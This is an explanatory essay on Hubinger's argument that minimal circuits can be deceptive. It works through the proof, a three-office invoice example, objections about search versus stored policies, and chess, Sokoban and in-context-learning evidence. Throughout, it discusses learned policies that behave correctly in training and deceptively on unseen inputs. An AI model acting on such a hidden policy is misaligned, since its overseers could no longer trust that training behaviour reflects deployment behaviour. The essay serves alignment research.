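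If the task scored the furniture as well as the people, the circuit would have to model the drawer properly, which would take up to 396,000 gates in this example. But the people may also look out of the window or telephone someone outside. Every task leaves something unscored, and a small circuit will save gates by modelling that part less accurately.

### Copying an agent and creating one

In these examples, the circuit copies its agent, at least roughly, from the world it has to predict. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* is instead about a circuit that runs its own search and finds a deceptive policy that nobody in the world was following. The agents in Xu's argument about the Solomonoff prior also aren't copied from the data, which need not contain any agents.

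Language models that learn only to predict text have been compared to the laws of physics, which govern agents without sharing their goals. A commenter on such models suggested testing whether a model is a predictor or an agent by giving it a prompt full of examples in which it behaved badly. An agent that wants to behave well should do so regardless of the examples, whereas a predictor should infer that it is predicting someone who behaves badly and continue in the same way. This test works only when the input contains evidence about whom to predict, so it can't be applied to the smuggler circuit, whose input contains only the order of the harbours.

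A copied agent can do as much damage as a new one if people act on its outputs, but the distinction affects which tasks a theorem has to exclude. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* restricts attention to tasks that don't require deception. This arguably excludes the smuggler task, because the smuggler's landings during training are a deception that the circuit has to reproduce. It doesn't exclude the question with spare steps, because every answer can be honest.

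Christiano's requirement that the task be "generic" would exclude all of these cases, but it would also exclude his own example of predicting his behaviour. It is also unclear which tasks require modelling an agent. Electricity demand depends on the decisions of millions of people, yet a forecaster can probably predict it from the weather and the calendar without modelling any of those people. The answer may therefore depend on how accurate the prediction has to be.

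## Hubinger's argument from learning inside the circuit

Hubinger's argument applies even to tasks without an agent. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* starts from tasks that come with their own training data, such as "classify this image according to this training data". The input is a set of labelled images and one unlabelled image. The labels might be species of birds in one set and diagnoses for X-rays in another, so a circuit that can handle any set has to work out from the examples which rule to apply. Machine learning researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

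The smallest circuit for such tasks may contain an inner search for a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) that fits the examples. The circuit then runs that policy on the new case. The result of the search changes with the input, so it can't be replaced with a constant as in the removal argument. Selection for size applies directly to the gates that carry out the search, but not to the policy it finds.

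Hubinger shows that if the minimal circuit for some set of tasks works by searching for a policy and running it, and the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one of these tasks, then there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

Hubinger wanted to know whether a strong enough penalty on computation could by itself make training produce aligned models. Experiments on existing systems might miss problems that appear only in much more capable ones, so he considered the theoretical limit in which training works perfectly, which is why his argument concerns exactly minimal circuits.

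### Tasks, threshold and predicate

Each task is a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one step at a time. A task $T$ has five parts:

- a set of states $X_T$, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions $A_T$;
- a starting distribution $p_T(x)$, the probability that an episode begins in state $x$;
- a transition function $P_T(x'\mid x,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ leads to state $x'$;
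- a reward $r_T(a\mid x)$ for taking action $a$ in state $x$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ can therefore map the present state alone to an action, and a circuit can compute $\pi$ by taking the bits of the state and returning the bits of the action. The circuit can learn from examples only if they are part of the state.

The value $V_T(\pi)$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect from the start of an episode, and $V_T(\pi\mid x)$ is the total it can expect from state $x$ onwards. Given a set of tasks $\mathcal T$ and a threshold $B$, Hubinger defines $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ as the smallest circuit that satisfies

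$$\mathbb E_{T\in\mathcal T}\,[V_T(\pi_{\text{learn}})]\ge B.$$

The average gives every task the same weight.

Hubinger represents deception with a predicate $C(\pi,x)$, which is true when policy $\pi$ behaves deceptively in state $x$. A policy counts as deceptive on a task if the predicate is true in at least one of the task's states. That state may have a starting probability of zero and be impossible to reach during training, in which case the policy's behaviour there doesn't affect its score. The predicate also doesn't depend on motives, so it can be true of a policy that has no objective.

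The second premise is that $\mathcal T$ contains a task $T_{\text{bad}}$ on which $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ finds a deceptive policy and runs it. The circuit then outputs what that policy outputs, so the predicate is also true of the circuit.

### Joining the tasks into one

Christiano asked about the smallest circuit for a single problem, but $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ is the smallest circuit for a set of problems. Hubinger therefore combines the set into one large task $T^*$. Some online copies of his post are missing the formulas for this step, so the ones below are reconstructed from his wording and the calculation that follows in the post.

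1. The states $X^*$ are the disjoint union of all the $X_T$. Every state of every task is included, and states from different tasks stay distinct even if they look alike.
2. In each state, the available actions are those of the task that the state came from.
3. The rewards also stay as they were: $r^*(a\mid x)=r_T(a\mid x)$ for $x$ in $X_T$.
4. An episode begins in a randomly chosen task, so $p^*(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\,p_T(x)$, where $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of tasks.
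5. Transitions within a task keep their probabilities, and transitions between tasks have probability zero. An episode therefore ends in the task where it began.
6. The threshold is the same: $B^*=B$.

Because no episode crosses from one task to another, the value of a state in $T^*$ equals its value in its original task. The value of the whole is then

$$V_{T^*}(\pi)=\int_{X^*}p^*(x)\,V_{T^*}(\pi\mid x)\,dx=\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\int_{X_T}p_T(x)\,V_T(\pi\mid x)\,dx=\mathbb E_{T\in\mathcal T}\,[V_T(\pi)].$$

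A circuit thus reaches the threshold on $T^*$ exactly when it does so on average over the set. The same circuits qualify in both cases, so the smallest circuit, or any tie for smallest, is also the same. $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ is therefore the minimal circuit for $T^*$. It is deceptive because $X^*$ contains every state of $T_{\text{bad}}$, including the one where $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ behaves deceptively.

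Keeping the states distinct amounts to labeling each one with its task. If only the circuits for $T^*$ could read that label, and not the circuits for the original set, they might use it to save gates, and the two minimal circuits could differ. The proof therefore needs the circuits to receive the same bits in both settings.

### Three offices and four gates

An example with three tasks is small enough to check by hand. A firm has offices in Leeds, Bristol and York, and wants a circuit that decides whether to pay each invoice. The circuit receives four bits. The signature bit is 1 if a director signed the invoice, and the delivery bit is 1 if the goods arrived. Each office also keeps on file an old invoice that a director signed although the goods never came, and the file bit is 1 if the office paid that invoice. The York bit is 1 if the office is in York.

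| Office | What it did with the old invoice | Intended rule | Invoices during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | paid it | pay if signed | all four combinations of signature and delivery |
| Bristol | refused it | pay if the goods arrived | all four combinations |
| York | paid it, as an exception | pay if the goods arrived | signed and delivered, or neither |

Each episode is one invoice, with a reward of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Within an office, the listed invoices are equally likely. The threshold is 1, so the circuit has to get every decision right.

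Four gates can do this by searching over two policies, "pay if signed" and "pay if the goods arrived", and selecting the one that agrees with how the office treated the old invoice. One AND gate passes the signature bit when the file bit is 1. A NOT gate reverses the file bit, and a second AND gate uses the result to pass the delivery bit when the file bit is 0. An OR gate combines the outputs of the two AND gates.

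In Bristol the file bit is 0, so the circuit selects "pay if the goods arrived". Given an unsigned invoice for goods that arrived, the first AND gate outputs 0, the second outputs 1, and the circuit correctly pays. In York the file bit is 1, so the circuit selects "pay if signed". That is the wrong policy for York, but every signed invoice there during training is for goods that arrived, so every training decision is right.

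After training, York receives a signed invoice for goods that never arrived, and the circuit pays it. Let the predicate $C$ be true when a circuit pays for undelivered goods in York. Then $C$ is true of this circuit, in a state whose starting probability was zero.

No smaller circuit gets every decision right. Leeds and Bristol together cover all eight combinations of the file, signature and delivery bits. Changing the file bit from 0 to 1 changes the right decision from refusal to payment if the invoice has only the signature, and from payment to refusal if it has only the delivery. A circuit of only AND and OR gates can't switch from payment to refusal here, because its output never falls when an input rises, so a correct circuit needs a NOT gate. It also needs at least three gates with two inputs. With only two, each of the three bits could enter the circuit at just one place, and a bit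 that enters at one place can't raise the output in one case and lower it in another.

A four-gate circuit that meets the threshold can't use the York bit either. This bit is always 0 in Leeds and Bristol, so a designer could fix it at 0 and remove any gate that reads it. That would leave three gates for Leeds and Bristol, but handling those cities takes four. Every minimal circuit therefore ignores the York bit and pays for the missing goods. A six-gate circuit could use the bit to apply the delivery rule in York.

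Joining the offices into one task changes none of this. Each of the eight invoices from Leeds and Bristol has a starting probability of 1/12, and each of the two from York has 1/6. The four-gate circuit has a value of $\frac13(1+1+1)=1$, and the reasoning that rules out smaller circuits still applies.

The two premises of the theorem can therefore both be true on a generous reading. The reading is generous because choosing between two ready-made policies is barely a search, and "pay if signed" has no objective of its own. The circuit satisfies the theorem because the predicate depends only on behaviour.

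### What an average threshold permits

If the firm lowers its threshold to 0.8, the smallest circuit has no gates. During training, a wire from the signature bit to the output is right on all of Leeds's and York's invoices and half of Bristol's, which averages 5/6. A wire from the delivery bit has the same average, because it is right on all of Bristol's and York's invoices and half of Leeds's. Both wires are minimal, but the firm would pay for York's missing goods only if it used the signature wire. With this threshold, whether the minimal circuit is deceptive depends on which wire the firm happens to use.

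Neither wire gets any information from the file. A small change in the threshold can therefore make the first premise false, because a circuit that does one task badly may be smaller than one that uses search to do every task correctly.

With more tasks, a circuit can do much worse on one of them and still meet the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each with a maximum value of 1, and the threshold is an average of 0.99. A circuit that scores 1 on 999 of them meets the threshold as long as it scores at least −9 on the last. If the designers assigned a value of −5 to a disaster in that task, a circuit that caused the disaster would still average 0.994. The same holds for a rare state within a single task.

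The policy that the search finds for $T_{\text{bad}}$ can therefore fail openly during training if the other tasks make up for it. Hubinger's broad use of "deceptive" covers this case, but it is much less worrying than a hidden failure, because anyone who checked the scores for each task would see it. A policy that performs well on the training inputs and fails elsewhere does not need this slack, as the York office example shows with a threshold of 1.

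One could instead require a minimum value on each task. Hubinger's construction does not cover that requirement, because a threshold on the value of $T^*$ applies to an average. The two requirements are equivalent only when the threshold is the highest possible average.

### How little the proof uses

A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception. It still works if one deletes the few sentences that mention deception and treats $C$ as any yes-or-no test of a policy in a state. For example, if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks wastes electricity on one of them, then there is a single task whose minimal circuit wastes electricity.

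The proof doesn't use the search either. It needs only that the circuit is minimal for an average threshold and that the predicate is true of it somewhere. The commenter summarised what is left in two statements:

- There is a set of tasks whose minimal circuit is deceptive on at least one of them.
- There is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

Hubinger's construction shows that the first statement implies the second. The second implies the first because a set can contain just one task, so the two statements are equivalent. Both were open problems, and the commenter suggested looking for other questions about minimal circuits that are equivalent to them.

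The proof depends on neither search nor gate count, so it would also work for circuit depth or program length. Whatever quantity one minimizes, the same candidates meet the same threshold, so the one with the lowest value is the same. Another commenter later noted that a similar reduction could probably be made for the L2 norm, a measure of how large a network's weights are, and said the real disagreement was over the premise that search is optimal.

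The equivalence is also close to how Christiano's question was already stated. In the version that came out of the discussion under *Open question*, a task is a distribution over inputs with a score for each output. A mixture of several such distributions is another distribution, so a set of tasks with an average score is already a single task. Hubinger combines tasks with many steps in the same way, but he also has to keep episodes from moving between tasks. The calculation is correct, but the argument's strength depends almost entirely on its premises.

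Hubinger agreed that one could make the proof much more general, but said that it rests on assumptions he would be less confident about in other situations. He included the account of search to explain why those assumptions might hold in this one.

### The case for the premises

Hubinger argues for the first premise on the grounds that learning seems to be the quickest way to handle tasks that come with their own training data, and that people use machine learning for such tasks. The *smallest* circuit might not do the same, since people use machine learning partly because they don't know how to write the solution directly.

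To support the second premise, he distinguishes a fast search from a search for fast policies. A search that has to use few gates may return whatever policy is easiest to find. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* he argues that this policy is likely to be simple, and simple policies could be deceptive for the same reason as the short programs in his argument against simplicity.

Hubinger describes the whole argument as a reduction, a term from complexity theory for showing that an answer to one question would settle another. He argues that the safety of minimal circuits depends on the safety of fast training procedures. If real-world data mostly follow simple patterns, these procedures have to favour simple models to some extent, and the safety of minimal circuits then depends on whether a preference for simplicity is dangerous. These claims about learning are plausible, but Hubinger does not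 prove any of them.

According to the theorem's conclusion, the single task is also *natural* if the original tasks are. Without the word "natural", the conclusion would be trivial. A researcher whom Hubinger mentored noted in a summary that a minimal circuit is obviously deceptive if the task itself requires deception. The theorem doesn't formally define "natural", and the proof doesn't show that a union of natural tasks is natural. Hubinger responds that his example needs only an environment varied enough to include some learning, as many realistic ones are. For example, an office assistant might sort invoices in the morning and learn a new filing system in the afternoon.

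In support, Hubinger cites Pedro Ortega and colleagues, who argued that meta-learning can arise spontaneously when a system of limited capacity trains on data from a single source. This puzzled one reader, because their proof shows only that training on one source can be equivalent to training on several, and doesn't address whether a trained model carries out a search. Hubinger agreed about the proof but took their broader point to be that a model can learn a learning algorithm even when nobody set it a meta-learning task. He counts a learning algorithm as a kind of search. Their broader point makes it more plausible that learning can appear inside a trained model, but it isn't evidence that the smallest circuit for any task learns, since systems trained in practice aren't minimal circuits.

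### A circuit that tries and a policy that does not

Unlike the daemon that Christiano first had in mind, the circuit in Hubinger's argument has no part that works out whether to cooperate. Hubinger writes that the circuit is in a meaningful sense "sort of trying to do the right thing", because it does its best to find and run a policy that solves the problem. But on some input, the easiest policy to find may be deceptive, and the circuit then produces outputs optimized for that policy's goals.

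*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines a mesa-optimizer as a whole network that carries out some optimization, not an agent inside it. By that definition the circuit is itself a mesa-optimizer, with the fairly harmless objective of finding a policy that fits the examples. It is an upstream optimizer, because fitting the examples normally leads to good performance on the new case. The policy it finds may be a downstream optimizer, which fits the examples only because the search would otherwise reject it.

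The policy may exist only as a pattern of signals while the circuit processes a particular input. Someone who examined the gates could find a search procedure with nothing wrong in it, because the unwanted objective would appear only when the search ran on the wrong data. Hubinger notes in a footnote that this danger differs from the one in the earlier paper, since the problem here may be the learned search process itself rather than the objective that a system learns.

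Hubinger concludes that penalizing computation might be part of a solution to the problem of unintended objectives, but can't be all of it. The theorem supports this conclusion only as far as its premises hold. Even if they don't hold, the theorem is still a good reason not to assume that a safe circuit runs only safe policies.

### How readers took the result

In 2021, Christiano accepted the argument, without a proof of either premise, as "a reasonably convincing negative answer", meaning that minimal circuits are not always free of daemons. A reviewer of his original post was more cautious and called Hubinger's work a promising framework for a negative answer.

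The person who hoped that the smallest circuit to give good advice would be too small to betray its users is at least one reader who misread the result. Another participant had replied that no such theorem exists for the simplest program, the fastest program or the minimal circuit. The first person then found Hubinger's post and thought its formal result contradicted this reply. The other participant explained that the result points in the opposite direction, and the first person admitted to not having read the post closely enough.

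A commenter who drafted a summary under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* made a different mistake. The commenter concluded that the fastest program is deceptive for at least some tasks, without saying that Hubinger had shown this only if the premises hold. The commenter was not convinced of the first premise, and asked why the fastest program would learn a good policy when it could have one built in.

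## When the smallest circuit searches and when it stores answers

Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who drafted that summary, raised the main objection to Hubinger's first premise. In the discussion under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, he argued that running a policy directly takes less computation than finding it first, so the smallest circuit should contain the policy without the search, even if nobody knows how to write that policy. This applies the removal argument to search as well as scheming.

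For several tasks, Shah imagined a circuit that uses nested tests to identify the task and then applies the best policy for it. In a predictable environment, the circuit needs to store only the actions along the best course, not a response to every possible situation. A 40-move game against an opponent whose replies are always the same takes 40 entries. If the opponent picks at random among ten replies to each move, a complete table needs about $10^{39}$ entries. Shah granted that randomness could make a table too big, but suggested that the circuit could then store larger building blocks instead of single actions.

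Hubinger agreed that the smallest circuit probably looks like a table when there are few tasks. But a table grows with every new task and a learning routine doesn't, so after some finite number of tasks the table becomes larger. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, which is bowl-shaped and so has no false minima. He would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at this.

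Suppose the input describes a curve by ten coefficients of 16 bits each. There are about $10^{48}$ such curves, so no table could cover the convex ones, even if only one in a billion billion is convex. A circuit can instead compute the slope at the middle of the range. The lowest point is to the left if the curve is rising there and to the right if it is falling. Each slope computation therefore halves the range left to search, and twenty of them locate the lowest point to within a millionth of the original range. If computing a slope takes 20,000 gates, the whole circuit takes about 400,000.

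Shah agreed that a table can't handle an unlimited set of functions, but he still expected the best circuit to consist of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. He thought people use learning when they don't know enough to write those heuristics down. For some families of functions he is clearly right. When $a$ is positive, the lowest point of $ax^2+bx+c$ is at $x=-b/(2a)$, which can be computed without search. No comparable formula is known for convex functions in general.

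Hubinger's example makes it plausible that some minimal circuits optimize. But they would optimize exactly the objective the task specifies, like the circuit that finds the shortest of ten routes. His first premise, however, concerns a search over policies.

### Where the costs cross

Suppose there are $K$ tasks and the policy for each takes $s$ gates. Storing all the policies costs about $Ks$ gates. A routine that learns the right policy from examples costs $L$ gates, whatever $K$ is. The two costs are equal when

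$$K=\frac{L}{s}.$$

If the learning routine takes a million gates and each policy takes a thousand, storing the policies takes fewer gates when there are fewer than 1,000 tasks, and the learning routine takes fewer when there are more.

This leaves out Shah's heuristics, which several tasks can share. A circuit that recognises birds and one that recognises butterflies could use the same gates to find outlines and colours. Suppose they share 100,000 gates and each task needs only 100 more.

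| Number of tasks | Separate policies | Shared heuristics | Learning routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Separate policies now give the smallest circuit only up to 111 tasks, and shared heuristics do so from there to 9,000. Learning gives the smallest circuit only above 9,000 tasks, which is nine times the earlier threshold. The threshold would rise to 90,000 if each task needed ten gates of its own instead of 100. If tasks need no gates of their own, as with the formula for the lowest point of a quadratic, learning never gives the smallest circuit.

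The calculation also assumes that the circuit can identify the task. This is easy if each task comes with a label. If the input has only 20 examples of the task instead, a circuit with stored policies may have to search too, though only through a fixed list. It would run every policy on every example to see which one fits, and also on the new case. That takes 21 copies of each policy, or 21,000 gates per task, so the learning routine needs fewer gates once there are about 48 tasks.

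A learning routine needs data to learn from. If the input contains only a task number and the policies follow no pattern, the circuit can't infer the right policy from the input, so it has to store the policy for each task. Examples in the input provide the missing information without adding gates for storage. This is why Hubinger's argument relies on tasks that come with their own training data.

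The boundary between heuristics and learning is not sharp. Abram Demski illustrated this in 2020 with a system that predicts the weather. If rainy days always come in pairs, one fixed rule is enough. If the chance of rain depends on how many days in a row it has rained, the system has to count them. If the patterns themselves keep changing, it has to work out the current pattern from recent weather. At some point, one general routine for adapting may be easier to learn than a separate rule for each pattern.

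### The price of trying every candidate

A minimal circuit can contain a search only if the search's result depends on the input. Even then, the search may need more gates than a lookup table, because each candidate needs its own gates.

*three questions about mesa optimizers* gives the example of a program, a few lines long, that takes a number $n$ of up to 30 bits and looks for the number $k$ below $n^{0.7}$ whose square leaves the largest remainder when divided by $n$. The program may have to try $2^{21}$ candidates, or about two million. If each remainder takes 10,000 gates to compute, a circuit that tries them all needs about 21 billion gates. A circuit that stores the answers in a table needs 21 output bits. By Shannon's estimate, each output bit takes about 36 million gates, so the table takes about 750 million in all and is 28 times smaller than the search circuit.

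With these figures, the search becomes smaller than the table once the numbers reach around 50 bits, because each extra input bit doubles the table but multiplies the number of candidates by only about 1.6. A cleverer method might be smaller than either.

Demski first assumed that a minimal circuit would never search, and would do something closer to memorising the results, compressed using some abstractions. Another participant replied that a circuit of about $t^2$ gates can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine. Memorising the answers takes exponentially many gates in the length of the input, so a search that also takes exponential time is roughly tied with memorising. The smallest circuit would run faster searches and memorise the results of slower ones. This is only a rough guide, because if the simulation squares the number of steps, a search that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps already needs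 about as many gates as a table for $n$-bit inputs.

Storing and searching can also work together, as they do in chess. Databases of the correct results for endgames (positions with few pieces left) can take up petabytes, while a program that computes those results takes only kilobytes. One commenter expected that a rule penalizing both storage and time would favour combining a few megabytes of tables for the most common endgames with a routine that works out the rest during play, using the tables to save time. The routine could serve many board games, with different tables for each.

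Every gate adds equally to a circuit's size, however rarely it is used, so how common an endgame is doesn't affect whether storing it makes the circuit smaller. But a table can still shorten a search. Suppose there are 30 legal moves in every position and the circuit looks four moves ahead. It has to evaluate $30^4=810{,}000$ final positions, which takes 810 million gates at 1,000 gates each. If a table can replace the search over the last two moves, the circuit only has to look up $30^2=900$ positions. Even if each of these needs its own copy of the table, the combined circuit is smaller as long as the table takes fewer than 900,000 gates.

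### Does training favour search?

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, made a similar objection about real networks. By "search" he meant a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had argued that training favours such processes because a search is a compressed form of the policy it finds. Vendrov replied that this confuses the length of a program with the amount of computation it needs. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order, but this can take a very long time.

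Programmers like short programs because they take less time to write. Training, however, works within a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov gave the example of 50 serial steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Any computation the network uses to try candidates is unavailable for a better policy. He therefore expected training to produce bundles of heuristics more often than searches.

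Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding the way through randomly generated mazes, where search is at little or no disadvantage. Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme, because simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out. Vendrov also noted that he was writing about the typical case, while Hubinger was asking whether one can rule out deception completely. Hubinger needs only some set of natural tasks for which the smallest circuit uses search, so an argument about typical tasks can't refute his premise.

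Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a search is any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution, and that trying every option is only the most wasteful form. He said that people who solve hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and consider few complete solutions. Vendrov agreed with this description but would not call such reasoning very search-like. In a circuit, a planner that uses stored heuristics to pick five promising plans needs gates to evaluate only those five. If minimal circuits search at all, they are more likely to do it this way than by brute force.

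A later commenter found it ironic that people had expected efficiency to rule out search, given how OpenAI's o-series reasoning models seem to work. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. But the network runs again for every word it writes, so their success is evidence that extra computation improves answers, not that the computation takes few gates.

### Chess networks with and without search

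Chess allows a more direct comparison, because the same network can play with or without an external search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The largest transformer had 270 million weights.

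The network predicts the value of each legal move, and a simple rule picks the move with the highest value. No program explores the positions that might follow. The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess.

This is close to what Shah's objection predicts. Stockfish did the searching in advance, and training stored a compressed version of the results in the weights. The compression lost some playing strength. In a tournament between programs, the largest network had a rating of 2299, while Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move had 2711.

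Results from the same tournament can be used to roughly compare the gains from search and from stored knowledge. The tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against themselves. Adding a search of 400 simulations raised the rating of Leela's move-choosing network from 2292 to 2858 and AlphaZero's from 1777 to 2470. Each simulation normally runs the network once, so the search multiplies the computation by about 400, or nearly nine doublings. Leela gained about 65 rating points per doubling of computation, and AlphaZero gained about 80. The transformers trained on Stockfish's estimates gained 274 points when they grew from 9 million weights to 270 million, or about 56 per doubling of weights, but the last doubling added only 40.

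These systems differ in their training and inputs, so the exact figures don't mean much. But they fit the idea of a crossover, a playing strength beyond which enlarging the network helps less than spending the same computation on looking ahead.

A network that plays chess without an external search may still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. The network keeps separate internal signals for each square of the board. They replaced the signals for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this reduced the network's probability of playing the right move.

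The square where the player's *following* move would land was unusually important. Disturbing the network's signals for that square in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. In log odds, this was more than three times the largest effect from any unrelated square. A simple classifier could also read that future move from the network's signals with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

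Such interventions are stronger evidence of looking ahead than good play is. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that finds grandmaster Nigel Short's famous king walk, but the network could have found it either by looking ahead or by recognising a pattern.

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In puzzles with a second promising line, disturbing the squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was hard to read. This counts against Vendrov's 2022 guess that AlphaZero's policy network doesn't search, which he made tentatively because such a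 network learns to imitate the result of a search.

Internal look-ahead doesn't always determine the move a network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the Leela network favours the winning move but the final layer doesn't. Look-ahead works normally in these positions. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of who will win is better for the correct move than for the one it plays. The later layers increasingly shift towards safe play, but most of the winning moves involve a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the internal signals to counteract this shift, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. A network can therefore contain a working search and still act on something else, so finding the search is not enough to identify the objective behind its behaviour.

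### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is closer to Vendrov's exception for mazes. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Each level has its own layout, which limits how much a stored plan can help.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planner. Simple classifiers could predict its future moves from its internal signals. The agent seemed to build several plans in parallel, working forwards and backwards at the same time, and to refine them when it had extra time to compute before moving.

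Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Some of its internal signals record, for each square, the direction in which a box there will go. The weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. A negative signal can travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another plan can replace it. This explains how the network builds and revises a plan, which is more than showing that its future moves can be read from its internal signals.

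These networks reuse the same weights at each internal step, whereas a circuit would need 15 more sets of gates to run 15 extra steps. Planning that needs few weights may therefore need many gates, and a collection of heuristics large enough to do the same task might still be smaller. Leela's network is stronger evidence for search in a minimal circuit because it looks ahead without using loops.

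### Learning from examples in the input

The chess and Sokoban networks search over moves, but Hubinger's argument requires a search over policies. The rules of chess never change, so training can fix a policy in advance, and only the choice of move depends on the position. In-context learning is closer to the search Hubinger's argument requires. A network receives a few examples of a task in its input, infers the rule, and applies it to a new case without changing its weights.

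A single layer of a transformer can perform a simple version of this. Suppose the examples are pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ and the rule is to multiply $x$ by an unknown number $w$. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from $w=0$ with step size $\eta$, gives after one step

$$w=\eta\sum_i x_i y_i,$$

so its prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$wx=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

The prediction is the step size times the sum of the known answers, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, can compute this if it uses the products directly as weights. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and a step size of 0.2, $w=0.2\times(2+8)=2$, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 6, which is correct. The layer never stores $w$ in its own weights, and different examples would produce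 a different rule. More layers can carry out more steps, each with its own gates.

MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* reports an early result of this kind. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can hold a small linear model in its internal signals, and studied networks trained specifically to learn from examples in the input. Jenner and colleagues note that such work tends to use simple problems that a single algorithm can solve. Akyürek's work supports Hubinger's claim that a network can contain a learning routine, but a linear model has no objective of its own and little scope for deception.

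For large language models, the evidence is harder to interpret. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, some readers argued that it had already learned arithmetic in training and used the examples in its input only to identify the task. In terms of the crossover, this would be a network that stores many policies and selects one. Others thought that training on sufficiently varied tasks would push models towards actually learning from the examples. Good performance after a few examples is compatible with both accounts. A better test would use a rule that resembles nothing in the training data, because the network could not have stored it.

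### From trained networks to minimal circuits

Any of these networks could be converted into a circuit, whose size would be an upper limit on the number of gates needed to reach the network's score. The Leela network gives such a limit for circuits that look ahead, and a network that played equally well using only heuristics would give one for circuits that don't. But Hubinger's premise also needs a lower limit, because it requires every circuit that doesn't search to be larger than the smallest one that does. Experiments can't establish this because they examine only the networks that training found. Proving it would also be very hard, since the exact minimum circuit size is known for only a few functions.

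Training also differs from a search for minimal circuits because engineers choose the size of the network beforehand. Gradient descent could use Leela's 109 million weights for look-ahead or for something else, but it couldn't reduce their number. The presence of look-ahead suggests that it improved the score more than the alternatives gradient descent could find. A smaller network without look-ahead might play just as well, even if training would never produce it. Conversely, when training produces a network that relies on heuristics, a network that searches might still be smaller, because gradient descent makes small changes and may miss it.

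A closer test would fix the required score and vary the number of tasks. For each number, researchers would look for the smallest network that reaches the score and check whether it stores its policies or learns them from the input. If the crossover calculation is roughly right, the smallest networks should switch from storing to learning as the number of tasks grows, and the switch should happen at a larger number of tasks when the tasks have more in common.

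## Whether a preference for small circuits reaches the searches inside them

If the smallest circuit for some task searches for a policy while it runs, that inner search may select by a standard other than size. If it also favored policies that use little computation, the removal argument would apply to those policies too, and a policy that works out whether to cooperate would lose to one that simply does the task. *Forwarding* is the property that a preference applied to a circuit also governs what the circuit's inner search selects. Hubinger's argument from learning inside the circuit is plausible only where forwarding fails.

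### What a faster winner is worth

The researcher whom Hubinger mentored in 2022 broke the running time of an inner search into parts. The search considers $n$ candidates. It takes $m$ steps to generate each one, $f$ to run it and $l$ to score it. The search then runs the winner once on the new case, which takes $f^*$ steps. The total is

$$n(m+f+l)+f^*.$$

Suppose $n$ is one million, $m$ and $l$ are 10, and $f$ and $f^*$ are 100. The search takes 120,000,100 steps, and the winner's final run is 100 of them. A winner that was twice as fast would save 50 steps, but looking at one more candidate to find it would add 120. The fastest search therefore stops at the first candidate that is good enough, no matter how much faster the later candidates are.

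The balance changes if the circuit uses the winner many times. With $k$ uses, the last term becomes $kf^*$, and halving $f^*$ saves $50k$ steps. Three uses save enough steps for one more candidate, and 2.4 million uses save enough for a second million. A task that supplies 20 labelled images and millions of unlabelled ones would therefore favour a search for fast policies. Hubinger's example has a single unlabelled image, so selecting for a fast winner has almost no benefit there.

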